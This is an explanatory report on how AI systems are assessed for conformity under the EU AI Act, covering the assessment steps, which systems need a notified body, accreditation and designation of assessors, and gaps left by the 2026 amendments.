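# Conformity assessment of AI systems: accreditation bodies, certifiers and consultancies

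## What is conformity assessment, and who takes part in it?

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets requirements stated in advance. A laboratory does it when it tests a kettle against an electrical safety standard, and so does an auditor who checks whether a hospital follows its own procedures. In artificial intelligence, the subject of assessment may be a program that ranks job applicants, the company that built the program, or the person who audits it. Some assessments are voluntary, while others are required by law before a product can be sold. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems before they reach the market, once its rules for those systems apply. High-risk systems are those with uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring and education, and those that serve as safety components in certain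 regulated products.

The field takes its vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international standards. The reference text, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), known as ISO/IEC 17000, defines a "specified requirement" as a "need or expectation that is stated". A requirement can be detailed (an error rate below a given figure) or general (the system must be fair), and much of what lawmakers require of AI is general. The assessor may find that the object does not meet the requirement. Assessing conformity with a detailed requirement is mostly a matter of measurement, but somebody must first decide what would count as meeting a general one, so ISO/IEC allows inspectors to use professional judgement when assessing conformity with general requirements.

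### Who assesses, and what document results

In a first-party assessment, an organisation checks what it makes or supplies. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user interest in the product, like a hospital that tries out diagnostic software before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user interest. ISO/IEC counts regulators as second parties because they represent the people who use the products, although in everyday speech a government inspector would be a typical third party.

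An internal audit is still first-party if the company hires an outside consultant to carry it out on its behalf and under its control. Independence here means only freedom from another organisation's control or authority. ISO/IEC defines impartiality separately, as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A certifier that a company neither owns nor directs can therefore be independent of that company while depending on its fees for income. Much of the argument about private certification is about whether such a certifier is also impartial.

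People often confuse the documents that conformity assessment produces. A test report records what a laboratory found when it measured a characteristic by a set procedure. It may include comments on whether the results meet a requirement, but the measurement alone is not a statement of conformity. A declaration is a supplier's own statement that its product meets the requirements. A certificate is the same kind of statement from a third party. A third-party statement that a certifier or laboratory meets the requirements for its work is called accreditation.

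The CE marking, the two letters on toys and phone chargers sold in Europe, is closer to a declaration than to a certificate. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix it, and by doing so the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity with every EU law that requires the mark. The letters alone do not show whether an outside assessor took part, though if one did, its identification number may appear beside them.

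A statement of conformity conveys assurance, but according to ISO/IEC it "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and asks a certifier to check it against a fairness standard. (The example is invented; the steps are those of ISO/IEC 17000.)

The certifier begins with selection, which means deciding which version of the software to examine, which records to request, and how many past rankings to draw and from which groups of applicants. ISO/IEC lets an assessor choose a sample by a fixed procedure, by an automated system or by professional judgement. The choice can limit what the assessment finds, since a sample with hardly any applicants over sixty cannot show how the software treats them.

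The next step is determination, in which the certifier gathers evidence. The certifier may test the software, inspect it, or audit the company's processes, which means collecting information and evaluating it objectively against the requirements. ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which confirms claims about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. For example, a certifier can verify the claim that the software ranked last year's men and women alike, but can at best validate the claim that it will do so for a new employer in another country.

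In the review, someone considers whether the selection and the evidence were suitable and adequate. The decision that follows states whether fulfilment of the requirements has been demonstrated. A refusal can therefore mean that the evidence was insufficient, without any finding that the software is unfair. For accreditation, the European Union requires that the people who make this decision are not the ones who carried out the assessment.

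If the decision is favourable, the certifier issues its statement, a step called attestation. The statement's scope is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. A certificate for version 3 of the software, used on applications in English, does not cover version 4 or applications in Polish unless the scope includes them.

The last step is surveillance, in which the certifier systematically repeats some of the earlier work to keep the statement of conformity valid. The certifier may suspend or withdraw the statement if the requirements are no longer met. The client can also ask for suspension or withdrawal, so a certificate's disappearance does not prove a failure. A draft of ISO/IEC 17067, a related standard, uses the same order of steps. Surveillance of a kettle mostly means checking that the factory still makes the same product, but software may change many times between two visits,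 so it matters more how often the certifier returns and which changes the company must report in the meantime.

### A product, a management system, a person

The objects of conformity assessment include products, services, data, claims, persons and organisations. Readers of AI certificates mostly encounter three of these, and can easily confuse a certificate for one with a certificate for another.

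A product certificate confirms that a particular version of a system met specified requirements. A management system certificate covers how an organisation is run. The best-known management system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies the policies and controls by which an organisation governs its AI. A certificate against it is evidence that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks and follows up on problems. The certificate could still be correct if the company sold a model that did badly on a fairness test, provided that its procedures handled such results as the standard requires. A certificate of personal competence confirms that an individual has the knowledge or skill for a task such as auditing AI. It does not certify that person's employer or the systems that person works with.

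The phrase "certified AI company" leaves out most of the useful information. A reader needs to know what was certified, against which requirements, the scope of the certificate and who issued it.

### Who decides what, and who pays

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides AI governance into five layers, from law at the top to certification at the bottom. For example, a law may require only that AI systems be fair. A standard then defines fairness, assessment procedures set the test methods, tools and metrics produce the numbers, and certification comes last. Governments and multilateral organisations own the top layer, standards organisations own the standards and assessment procedures, researchers and industry own the tools, and developers and auditors own certification. The framework is a proposal, so it does not prove that power has moved to the lower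 layers, but it does show how many choices remain after a legislature passes a law.

For the EU, the parties and their income look roughly like this:

| Party | What it decides | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker | What a product must achieve before anyone may sell it, and when an outside assessor must take part | Taxpayers |
| Standards body | Which technical requirements turn the law's general terms into something an assessor can check | Buyers of standards, its members and, in part, public funds |
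| Accreditation body | Whether a certifier is competent and impartial for a named task | Certifiers, through fees, and the state |
| Notifying authority | Which assessors may carry out the assessments that a particular EU law requires | The state |
| Certifier | Whether the evidence shows that this product, organisation or person meets the requirements | The applicant, for an AI system usually its provider |
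| Provider (the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name) | How to build and document the system and, in many cases, whether it conforms | Its customers |
| Consultancy | Nothing formally; it advises the provider on how to prepare | The provider |
| Market surveillance authority | Whether a product already on sale may stay there | The state |

The fourth party handles notification, which is mostly official recognition. According to *Notification*, by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, this authority tells the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated an assessor. From then on, the assessor is a "notified body".

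Providers pay their certifiers, and this payment attracts the most criticism. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars object to leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Its four authors all work at the German accreditation body, which supervises such assessors. The worry is presumably that a certifier that often refuses certificates may lose clients to a more lenient one. The contract gives certifiers a motive to be lenient, but whether they act on it is an empirical question.

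EU law removes some of that motive for the accreditation bodies that supervise certifiers. Each member state has a single accreditation body, which may not make a profit, sell consultancy, hold shares in a certifier or compete with its counterparts abroad. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a European Parliament research briefing, describes accreditation as control exercised in the public domain and "not as a commercial activity". Certifiers still pay the bodies that supervise them. The regulation sets no scale of fees, but it requires the state to provide resources for, among other things, tasks that "are not self-financing", which implies that other tasks do pay for themselves. Unlike a certifier's own clients, however, a dissatisfied certifier has almost nowhere else to go, because it must normally apply to the accreditation body of its own country.

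Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell them, but recent EU case law, as Ashton recounts, requires free access to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request, with its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The industry association BusinessEurope wants a legal basis for compensation if the texts become free. In October 2026 the Commission proposed putting harmonised standards in dedicated repositories, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), so someone other than the reader may soon pay part of their cost.

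Market surveillance authorities are the publicly funded backstop to all the other participants, and they are stretched. According to Commission figures cited by Ashton, they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, a level the Commission itself calls "insufficient". The figure covers products in general and is not a forecast for AI. But when a provider assesses its own AI system without a certifier, these limited checks may be the first outside scrutiny the system gets.

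### The framework of 2008

This arrangement is older than AI regulation. The EU had been making product law under what it called the New Approach, which the New Legislative Framework now covers, according to *Blue Guide updated* from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards. Lawmakers created the framework through two acts adopted on the same day in July 2008. Regulation 765/2008 set rules for accreditation, the CE marking and market surveillance, though a separate regulation took over market surveillance in 2019. Decision 768/2008 is a template for later laws. The European Parliament's summary of it, *Common framework for the marketing of products* (2008), describes common principles and reference provisions for use across sectors. These include eight assessment procedures, or modules, lettered A to H, which differ in how much the manufacturer does alone and how far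 an outside body takes part. Under the framework, private bodies may check products against requirements, and a public, non-profit accreditation body in each country oversees those bodies.

The AI Act uses this model because AI was going into machinery, toys and medical devices that already had to pass an assessment, and the Commission wanted to spare manufacturers a second one. Jacobs and colleagues explain that most of those product laws follow the 2008 template, so the drafters could add the AI requirements to existing procedures. The Act therefore depends on procedures made for other products, and Jacobs and colleagues doubt that all of them suit risks specific to AI. The Act also covers systems that are not part of such products, such as software that selects job applicants, and for most of those the provider carries out the assessment itself.

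The framework is now due for revision. On 5 October 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, still described the reform as upcoming. Two days later, EUbusiness reported the Commission's proposal for a new regulation on standardisation, which the Commission expects to cut the average time it takes to develop a standard from six years to four. New modules would still reach AI providers slowly. Jacobs and colleagues point out that lawmakers would have to write any change to the 2008 template into the individual product laws, and could alter it again in the process.

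## Which AI systems must an outside body assess under EU law?

The AI Act requires an outside assessor for some high-risk AI systems and lets providers assess the rest themselves. Article 43 sets out which systems need an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of that article and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the resulting text in a marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

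Who assesses a high-risk system depends first on why it is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which fall into eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. A system with a listed use is high-risk unless its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

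Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk only if that law requires a third-party assessment before sale. The AI Act applies alongside the product laws in Section A of the annex, but leaves nearly everything to the product laws in Section B.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
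|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Any other biometric system on the list | A notified body or, for certain public users, a market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| System for another listed use, such as hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
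| AI in a Section A product, such as a medical device, toy or lift | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery (Section B since July 2026) | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI model as such | Nobody; the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider | 2 August 2025 |

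### Biometric systems

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which the Act ever requires a notified body. This area covers systems that recognize emotions, sort people by sensitive characteristics, or identify people remotely, which means without their active involvement and by comparing their biometric data with a database. Annex III excludes systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it.

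Whether a notified body must take part depends on how far the provider has followed technical standards. A provider that has applied the harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between two procedures. It can use internal control under Annex VI, which involves no outside body, or have a notified body assess its quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation under Annex VII. The Commission can adopt common specifications when the standards bodies do not deliver suitable standards.

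The provider must use Annex VII if neither standards nor common specifications are available, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if common specifications exist but it has not applied them. It must also use Annex VII if the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, but only for the restricted part.

A provider that applies a standard in full can therefore avoid an outside assessment. The weakness is that a provider using internal control also judges whether it has applied the standard in full. A market surveillance authority may later disagree, but by then the system may have been in use for some time.

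Under Annex VII, the provider may normally choose any notified body. But if law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, are to put the system into service, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body (for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor). This exception doesn't make an Annex VII assessment compulsory. As Article 43 is worded, a provider that has applied the standards in full could still use internal control for a system it sells to the police.

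Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may allow a specific system onto its national market while the assessment is still under way if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security, and the authority itself concludes that the system meets the requirements. In urgent cases, the police or civil protection authorities may start using the system and ask for permission during or after the use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

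### Uses that providers assess themselves

Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system, for the other seven areas of Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including benefits, credit and health insurance), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can therefore market software that filters job applications, or a tool that helps the police estimate whether someone will reoffend, without an outside assessment. This applies even if no harmonised standard exists, whereas a biometric provider would have to go to a notified body in that case.

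Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. The provider also examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years, affixes the CE marking and registers the system.

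Jacobs and colleagues point out that the assessment under Annex VI is a one-time assessment. The provider must still monitor its system after sale and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but no assessor checks whether it does, because Annex VI has no counterpart to the surveillance that a notified body carries out under Annex VII.

The Commission can change this without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to any of the seven areas, and either the European Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting within three months. Before acting, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore be a reason to let providers keep assessing themselves, even if internal control was working badly.

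### A stadium system under Annex VII

Suppose a firm sells stadiums a system that compares the faces of arriving spectators with photographs of people banned from the ground. This is remote biometric identification because the spectators do nothing to take part. If they looked into a camera to confirm that a season ticket was theirs, the system would only verify identity and would fall outside Annex III's list. The firm has applied only part of the relevant harmonised standard, so it must have a notified body assess the system under Annex VII. A certificate will not establish that a club may use the system, since Annex III covers biometrics only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law.

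The firm submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the product's technical documentation. It lists the AI systems that the quality system covers and explains how it keeps the quality system adequate. It also declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to any other notified body, which makes it harder to try several at once and choose the most lenient. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, so a rejected firm would also find it hard to start again with another body.

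In the quality system audit, the notified body determines whether the firm's procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. Article 17 requires, among other things, a system for monitoring the product after sale. For this firm, that would include how it collects and responds to reports of false matches from stadiums.

The technical documentation describes the AI system itself. Annex IV requires it to include the system's intended purpose, the main design choices, where the training data came from and how the firm labelled them, arrangements for human oversight, and signed and dated test reports. The firm must also give the system's accuracy for each group on whom clubs will use it. An average error rate for all spectators would not be enough if the system misidentified some groups much more often than others.

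The notified body first examines these documents. Under *Annex VII*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, it also receives full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its task, remotely if appropriate. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the firm's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

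The notified body may request access to the model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and trade secret and intellectual property law still applies. A notified body that finds the firm's documents and tests convincing could therefore certify a face recognition system without examining the model, and perhaps without running the system itself.

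If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the provider and the system and states the examination's conclusions and any conditions for the certificate's validity. The certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system such as this one and up to five for AI in Annex I products, and the notified body can extend it after a reassessment. If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and the firm must be able to appeal. If the refusal is due to the training data, the firm must retrain the system before applying again.

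Once the firm has the certificate, it signs its declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database, attaching a scanned copy of the certificate.

After certification, the notified body keeps the firm under surveillance. It carries out periodic audits, for which Annex VII sets no interval, and may test the certified system again. It has a right of access to the premises where the firm designs, develops and tests its systems. Annex VII does not require it to visit a stadium, where bad light or a crowded gate would cause trouble, so the auditor will depend heavily on the firm's own monitoring to learn about such problems.

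The firm must also report planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the system needs a new assessment. Adding a function that detects anger in the crowd, for example, would change the intended purpose and make a new assessment hard to avoid. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the original documentation do not count as substantial modifications. Notified bodies will presumably have to work out in practice how broadly a provider may describe such changes.

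If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the firm corrects the problem by a set deadline.

### AI inside regulated products

Section A of Annex I now contains eleven product laws, which cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, protective equipment, medical devices and other products. A provider of high-risk AI in one of these products follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The same applies if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.

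A product with high-risk AI does not always need assessment by a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer forgo this assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Lawmakers clarified in 2026 that a manufacturer doesn't have to choose a third-party assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI safety component.

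Jacobs and colleagues tabulated which assessment procedures, or combinations of them, the product laws let manufacturers choose for each product category. Each of the eight modules in the 2008 template is used for at least one category. Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics have their own procedures.

Annex VII of the AI Act is largely the same as module H1, in which an outside body examines both the product's design and the manufacturer's full quality assurance. In the mapping, H1 appears only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Other laws often offer module B, in which a notified body examines the product type, combined with module C, in which the manufacturer ensures that production conforms to that type. Neither module includes a compulsory audit of the quality management system. Two equally complex AI systems can therefore undergo quite different assessments because one is in a lift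 and the other in a pressure vessel.

### The gaps, checked against the adopted law

The journal accepted the article in March 2026, before lawmakers had settled the amendments. The article's remarks on reform therefore concern the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), and the final text has made some of them outdated.

The quality system audit is the clearest example. Under the original Article 43(3), notified bodies had to examine the technical documentation of AI in products, but they audited the quality management system only if the product law required it. Jacobs and colleagues consider a one-off examination inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque. Such a system's behaviour can change after the examination, so they want the assessor to also look at how the company handles unexpected behaviour.

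The Commission proposed to add the missing audit, but also to delete the sentence that made examination of the AI system compulsory. The paper warned that this would create the opposite gap. Under module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, an assessor could have approved the company's procedures without assessing the AI system itself.

The adopted Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and keeps the Annex VII points on technical documentation, access to data, further tests and access to the model. It also adds the point on surveillance, so periodic audits now apply to AI in products. Formally, this meets the paper's demand that both the organisation and the system be assessed.

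It is not obvious how the new audit works for a manufacturer that relies on standards instead of a notified body. Article 43(3) applies points of Annex VII that assign the audit to a notified body, but a later paragraph of the same article preserves a route without one. According to the preamble, products with high-risk AI do not automatically need assessment by a notified body, so the manufacturer would presumably assess its own quality system.

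The Commission must also adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases it can limit some of the AI Act's duties, including the Article 17 requirement for a quality management system. The overall level of protection must not fall. These rules will partly determine how much an assessor still has to audit under the AI Act.

A more basic criticism is that a product counts as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, and lawmakers mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind. If they thought a product safe enough for its manufacturer to assess alone, adding an AI safety component does not change its classification, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous. Jacobs and colleagues find this surprising because, according to the Act's preamble, AI can bring risks that product laws do not address.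 The machinery law partly solves the problem by requiring an outside assessment for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, but most of the other laws have no comparable rule.

The 2026 amendments keep the test but slightly narrow the high-risk group. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes unrelated to safety is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. If a product needs third-party assessment only because of an issue such as harmless radio interference, that assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk.

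The test can miss custom-made medical devices that could cause serious harm. Under the EU's medical devices law, custom-made devices are exempt from third-party assessment, even in risk classes where mass-produced devices need it, unless they are implantable and in class III, the highest class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Such software belongs to class III but isn't implantable, so it needs no outside assessment and therefore isn't high-risk under the AI Act either. The provider then doesn't have to involve a notified body or meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

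The medical devices law imposes other safeguards on custom-made devices, but the paper argues that lawmakers probably created the gap by accident and calls for urgent correction. The amending law contains no provision on custom-made devices. Its new definition of a safety component does not help, because the software still does not meet the other condition, that a third-party assessment is required. The gap therefore remains unless the particular use also appears in Annex III.

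The authors also found the law ambiguous about products whose manufacturers can avoid an outside assessor by following standards. Read strictly, the law does not "require" a third-party assessment of such a product, so its AI would never be high-risk. This would exclude toys, certain boats and some machines. But then the rule that these manufacturers must also apply AI standards would never apply. The authors therefore argue for ignoring the standards option when classifying a product. Lawmakers did not reword the test in 2026, but their new text supports the authors' reading. It lets manufacturers of high-risk products keep the option to rely on standards, and under the strict reading no high-risk product would have that option.

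### Machinery moves to Section B

The original AI Act listed machinery in Section A, but the European Union moved it to Section B in 2026, citing possible overlaps between the Act and machinery law and the need for simpler rules. Section B also contains the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. Most of the AI Act, including Article 43, does not apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products.

The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery law that must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Until there are standards for AI under the machinery law, a manufacturer can use those written for the AI Act and gain the presumption of conformity.

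The level of protection is meant to stay the same, but the assessment procedure might change. The Commission can now add health and safety requirements to the machinery law, but this new power does not cover the assessment procedures, and according to the mapping, manufacturers of the riskiest machines can choose modules B and C. The new combination of system examination, quality audit and surveillance in Article 43(3) therefore does not carry over automatically. A notified body may have to assess quality management as one of the new requirements, but modules B and C do not provide for regular surveillance of it. The gap that Jacobs and colleagues described could remain in machinery, the one sector whose law already had a special rule for machine learning.

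### When notified bodies act for the Commission

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not need a certificate. Conformity assessment under the Act applies to high-risk systems, and a model on its own is not one. Providers of these models have separate obligations, which the Commission's AI Office supervises.

A high-risk system built on a model needs the usual assessment. If the model comes from another company, that company and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. That agreement could strongly affect whether a notified body can examine the model's parameters as a last resort.

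Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions that include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the new Article 75(1e) puts the AI Office in charge of that assessment. The Commission must entrust the tests and assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the task with immediate effect if a notified body performs badly. Since products are mostly excluded and Article 43 otherwise requires outside assessment only for biometrics, the rule will mainly concern biometric systems. It would cover the stadium firm if the firm had built its face recognition on its own general-purpose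 model.

The provider in such a case applies to the Commission, which seems to mean that the Commission chooses the assessor. That would weaken notified bodies' incentive to attract clients by being lenient. However, the provider pays the notified body directly, as usual.

### The dates, and who can avoid them

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. Lawmakers postponed both dates because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

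The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before then may go on selling units of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. The stadium firm could avoid the notified body by selling its first system in November 2027 and leaving the design unchanged. That may be difficult with software that needs frequent improvement, but the exemption gives providers a reason to put off larger changes. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

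For AI in products, the timetable also depends on having enough qualified assessors. Notified bodies that already work under a Section A product law may assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that this leaves enough time. In its comments on the political agreement that preceded the final law, it expected designation procedures to start in early 2027 at best. That would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and assess the devices. Team-NB's members have an interest in quick designation because they would earn money from these assessments, but they also know how long designation took under earlier product laws. Team-NB adds that the late arrival of harmonised standards will make the assessments more complex.

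## Who decides that an assessor is fit to assess AI?

A company that wants to issue certificates under Annex VII of the AI Act normally needs two approvals. An accreditation body examines whether the company is competent and impartial. A notifying authority then decides whether to designate it as a notified body. Accreditation alone doesn't entitle a company to issue these certificates, although industry announcements sometimes give that impression.

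### From application to surveillance

Accreditation always has a scope, which lists the tasks for which the accreditation body has examined the certifier's competence. A certifier accredited only for lifts has not shown that it can assess face recognition. Applicants to the Dutch accreditation body, the RvA, must state whether they want to become notified bodies. According to its *Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025), the RvA then matches the scope to the way NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies, records notifications.

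The accreditation body first reviews documents, such as the applicant's procedures, staff qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest. Its assessors then visit the applicant, examine files and watch the applicant's auditors at work with a client. Watching the auditors, called witnessing, lets the assessors see whether they follow the written rules. For example, assessors can see whether an auditor follows the certifier's rule on sampling or accepts whichever files the client offers.

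An accreditation body can witness a certifier's audit only if a client wants one. For ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary standard for AI management systems, the RvA began with three certifiers and planned to accept others only after assessing and witnessing them. According to the RvA's *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001*, the three shared the development costs equally, and certifiers that join in the first two years after the pilot pay €1,750 each. Clients for Annex VII are harder to find because no provider needs that certificate before December 2027. Accreditation bodies may have to rely on trial assessments until then.

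If the assessors find that the applicant does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity. Under a Dutch rule (RvA, 2022), the applicant can take corrective measures before the RvA decides on accreditation. The RvA then checks accredited organisations every year and reassesses them periodically, according to the Algorithm Register's *Accreditation Council*, a Dutch government page.

An accreditation body can narrow, suspend or withdraw an accreditation. The Spanish body ENAC warns of this in its scope document for a certifier of persons, *Anexo Técnico / Technical Annex* (2022), and refers readers to its website to confirm that the accreditation is still valid. A company's copy of an accreditation certificate is therefore weak evidence of the accreditation's current status.

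### What the standards demand

Each kind of assessor has its own standard, and so do the accreditation bodies.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Impartiality, competent assessors, witnessing and regular reassessment |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluation against stated product requirements, and a decision by people who did not carry out the evaluation |
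| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competent audit teams, an initial audit in two stages, and regular surveillance |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Independence, and inspectors qualified to make professional judgements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Valid methods, suitable equipment and attention to measurement uncertainty |

A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems.

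Annex VII calls for expertise in both quality management and the AI system itself. A certifier accredited only under 17021-1 would have shown that it can audit procedures, but not that it can judge a face recognition system's error rates. An inspection body accredited only under 17020 would have shown that it can examine the system, but not that it can audit quality management.

The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, prefers 17065 for Annex VII on the grounds that the procedure involves "more than just a QMS audit" and that assessing technical documentation belongs to product certification. Jacobs and colleagues quote and endorse this reasoning. At the time of their paper, neither the EU nor any member state had specified a standard for Annex VII, so EA's non-binding expert opinion served in place of a formal requirement.

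For AI in products, EA's preferred standard depends on the procedure in the product law. In several cases where the assessor examines full quality assurance under module H, for example for radio equipment, EA prefers 17021-1 with added requirements from 17020, so that the auditors also have product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these combinations make assessors competent for both parts of the work. They base this on the text of the standards, not on how well accredited bodies have assessed AI.

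Another problem is that, until the technical standards for AI are final, two certifiers with the same accreditation scope may test the same property by different methods. According to EA's *Technical Management Board meeting 16-17 February* (2026), a scope may not refer to a draft standard, except as a method that the assessor has itself developed and validated. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of the seven main draft standards for the AI Act, the one on quality management, had completed its public enquiry by January 2026.

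### Accreditation bodies evaluate one another

EA arranges for staff from several accreditation bodies to evaluate another one. A council then decides for which activities that body may sign EA's recognition agreement. By January 2026, 44 members had signed (EA, 2026). In the first half of 2026, the council confirmed Austria's accreditation body for seven activities, including product certification, and added two more, according to a later EA report (2026).

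Under this system, a certifier does not need a separate accreditation in each country. The Dutch government's *Accreditation inspection bodies and laboratories* says that an accreditation from another EU country is valid in the Netherlands, and vice versa.

Outside Europe, ILAC used to coordinate recognition for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF for certifiers. They merged in 2026 into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, and EA now addresses its reports to the new organisation. Even with international recognition, an assessor from outside the EU can act as a notified body under the AI Act only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets equivalent requirements.

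Peer evaluation gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, since their colleagues will later evaluate them. They also have a reason to be strict, because they must accept the accreditations that the other body grants. For AI, a more specific problem is that recognition covers broad activities. Being a signatory for product certification is evidence that a body accredits product certifiers properly, but that category includes toys and boilers as well as software, so it is not evidence that the body's assessors know how to test a model for bias.

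EA has recently tightened its common rules. *Notified bodies*, from the Italian accreditation body Accredia, reports that EA's revised document on accreditation for notification has a new chapter on subcontracting, and that accreditation bodies must apply the new requirements by 25 June 2027. The chapter could matter a good deal for AI if certifiers hire specialist firms to do the testing.

The law on accreditation may change too. The revision of the 2008 product framework began in 2025 and was to continue in 2026, according to the RvA's *Our valuable relationships*. Jacobs and colleagues point out that changes to Regulation 765/2008, which governs accreditation, would take effect at once, unlike new assessment modules. The revision could therefore affect how AI assessors are approved sooner than it affects the procedures they follow.

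### Designation by a public authority

Member states designate notified bodies, and each state must have at least one notifying authority. A member state can leave the assessment and monitoring of notified bodies to the accreditation body, as Pinto (2025) explains in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, but designation remains a separate decision.

Article 31 of the Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, sets the conditions for notified bodies. A notified body must be a legal entity in a member state and be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the AI system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. They also may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. The body must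 have suitable cybersecurity, procedures to protect confidential information and, unless the state assumes liability, liability insurance.

The body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who have experience with the relevant types of AI systems and know the Act's requirements. It may use subcontractors if the provider agrees, but it needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work, so a firm that merely passed the tests on to a university laboratory would not qualify.

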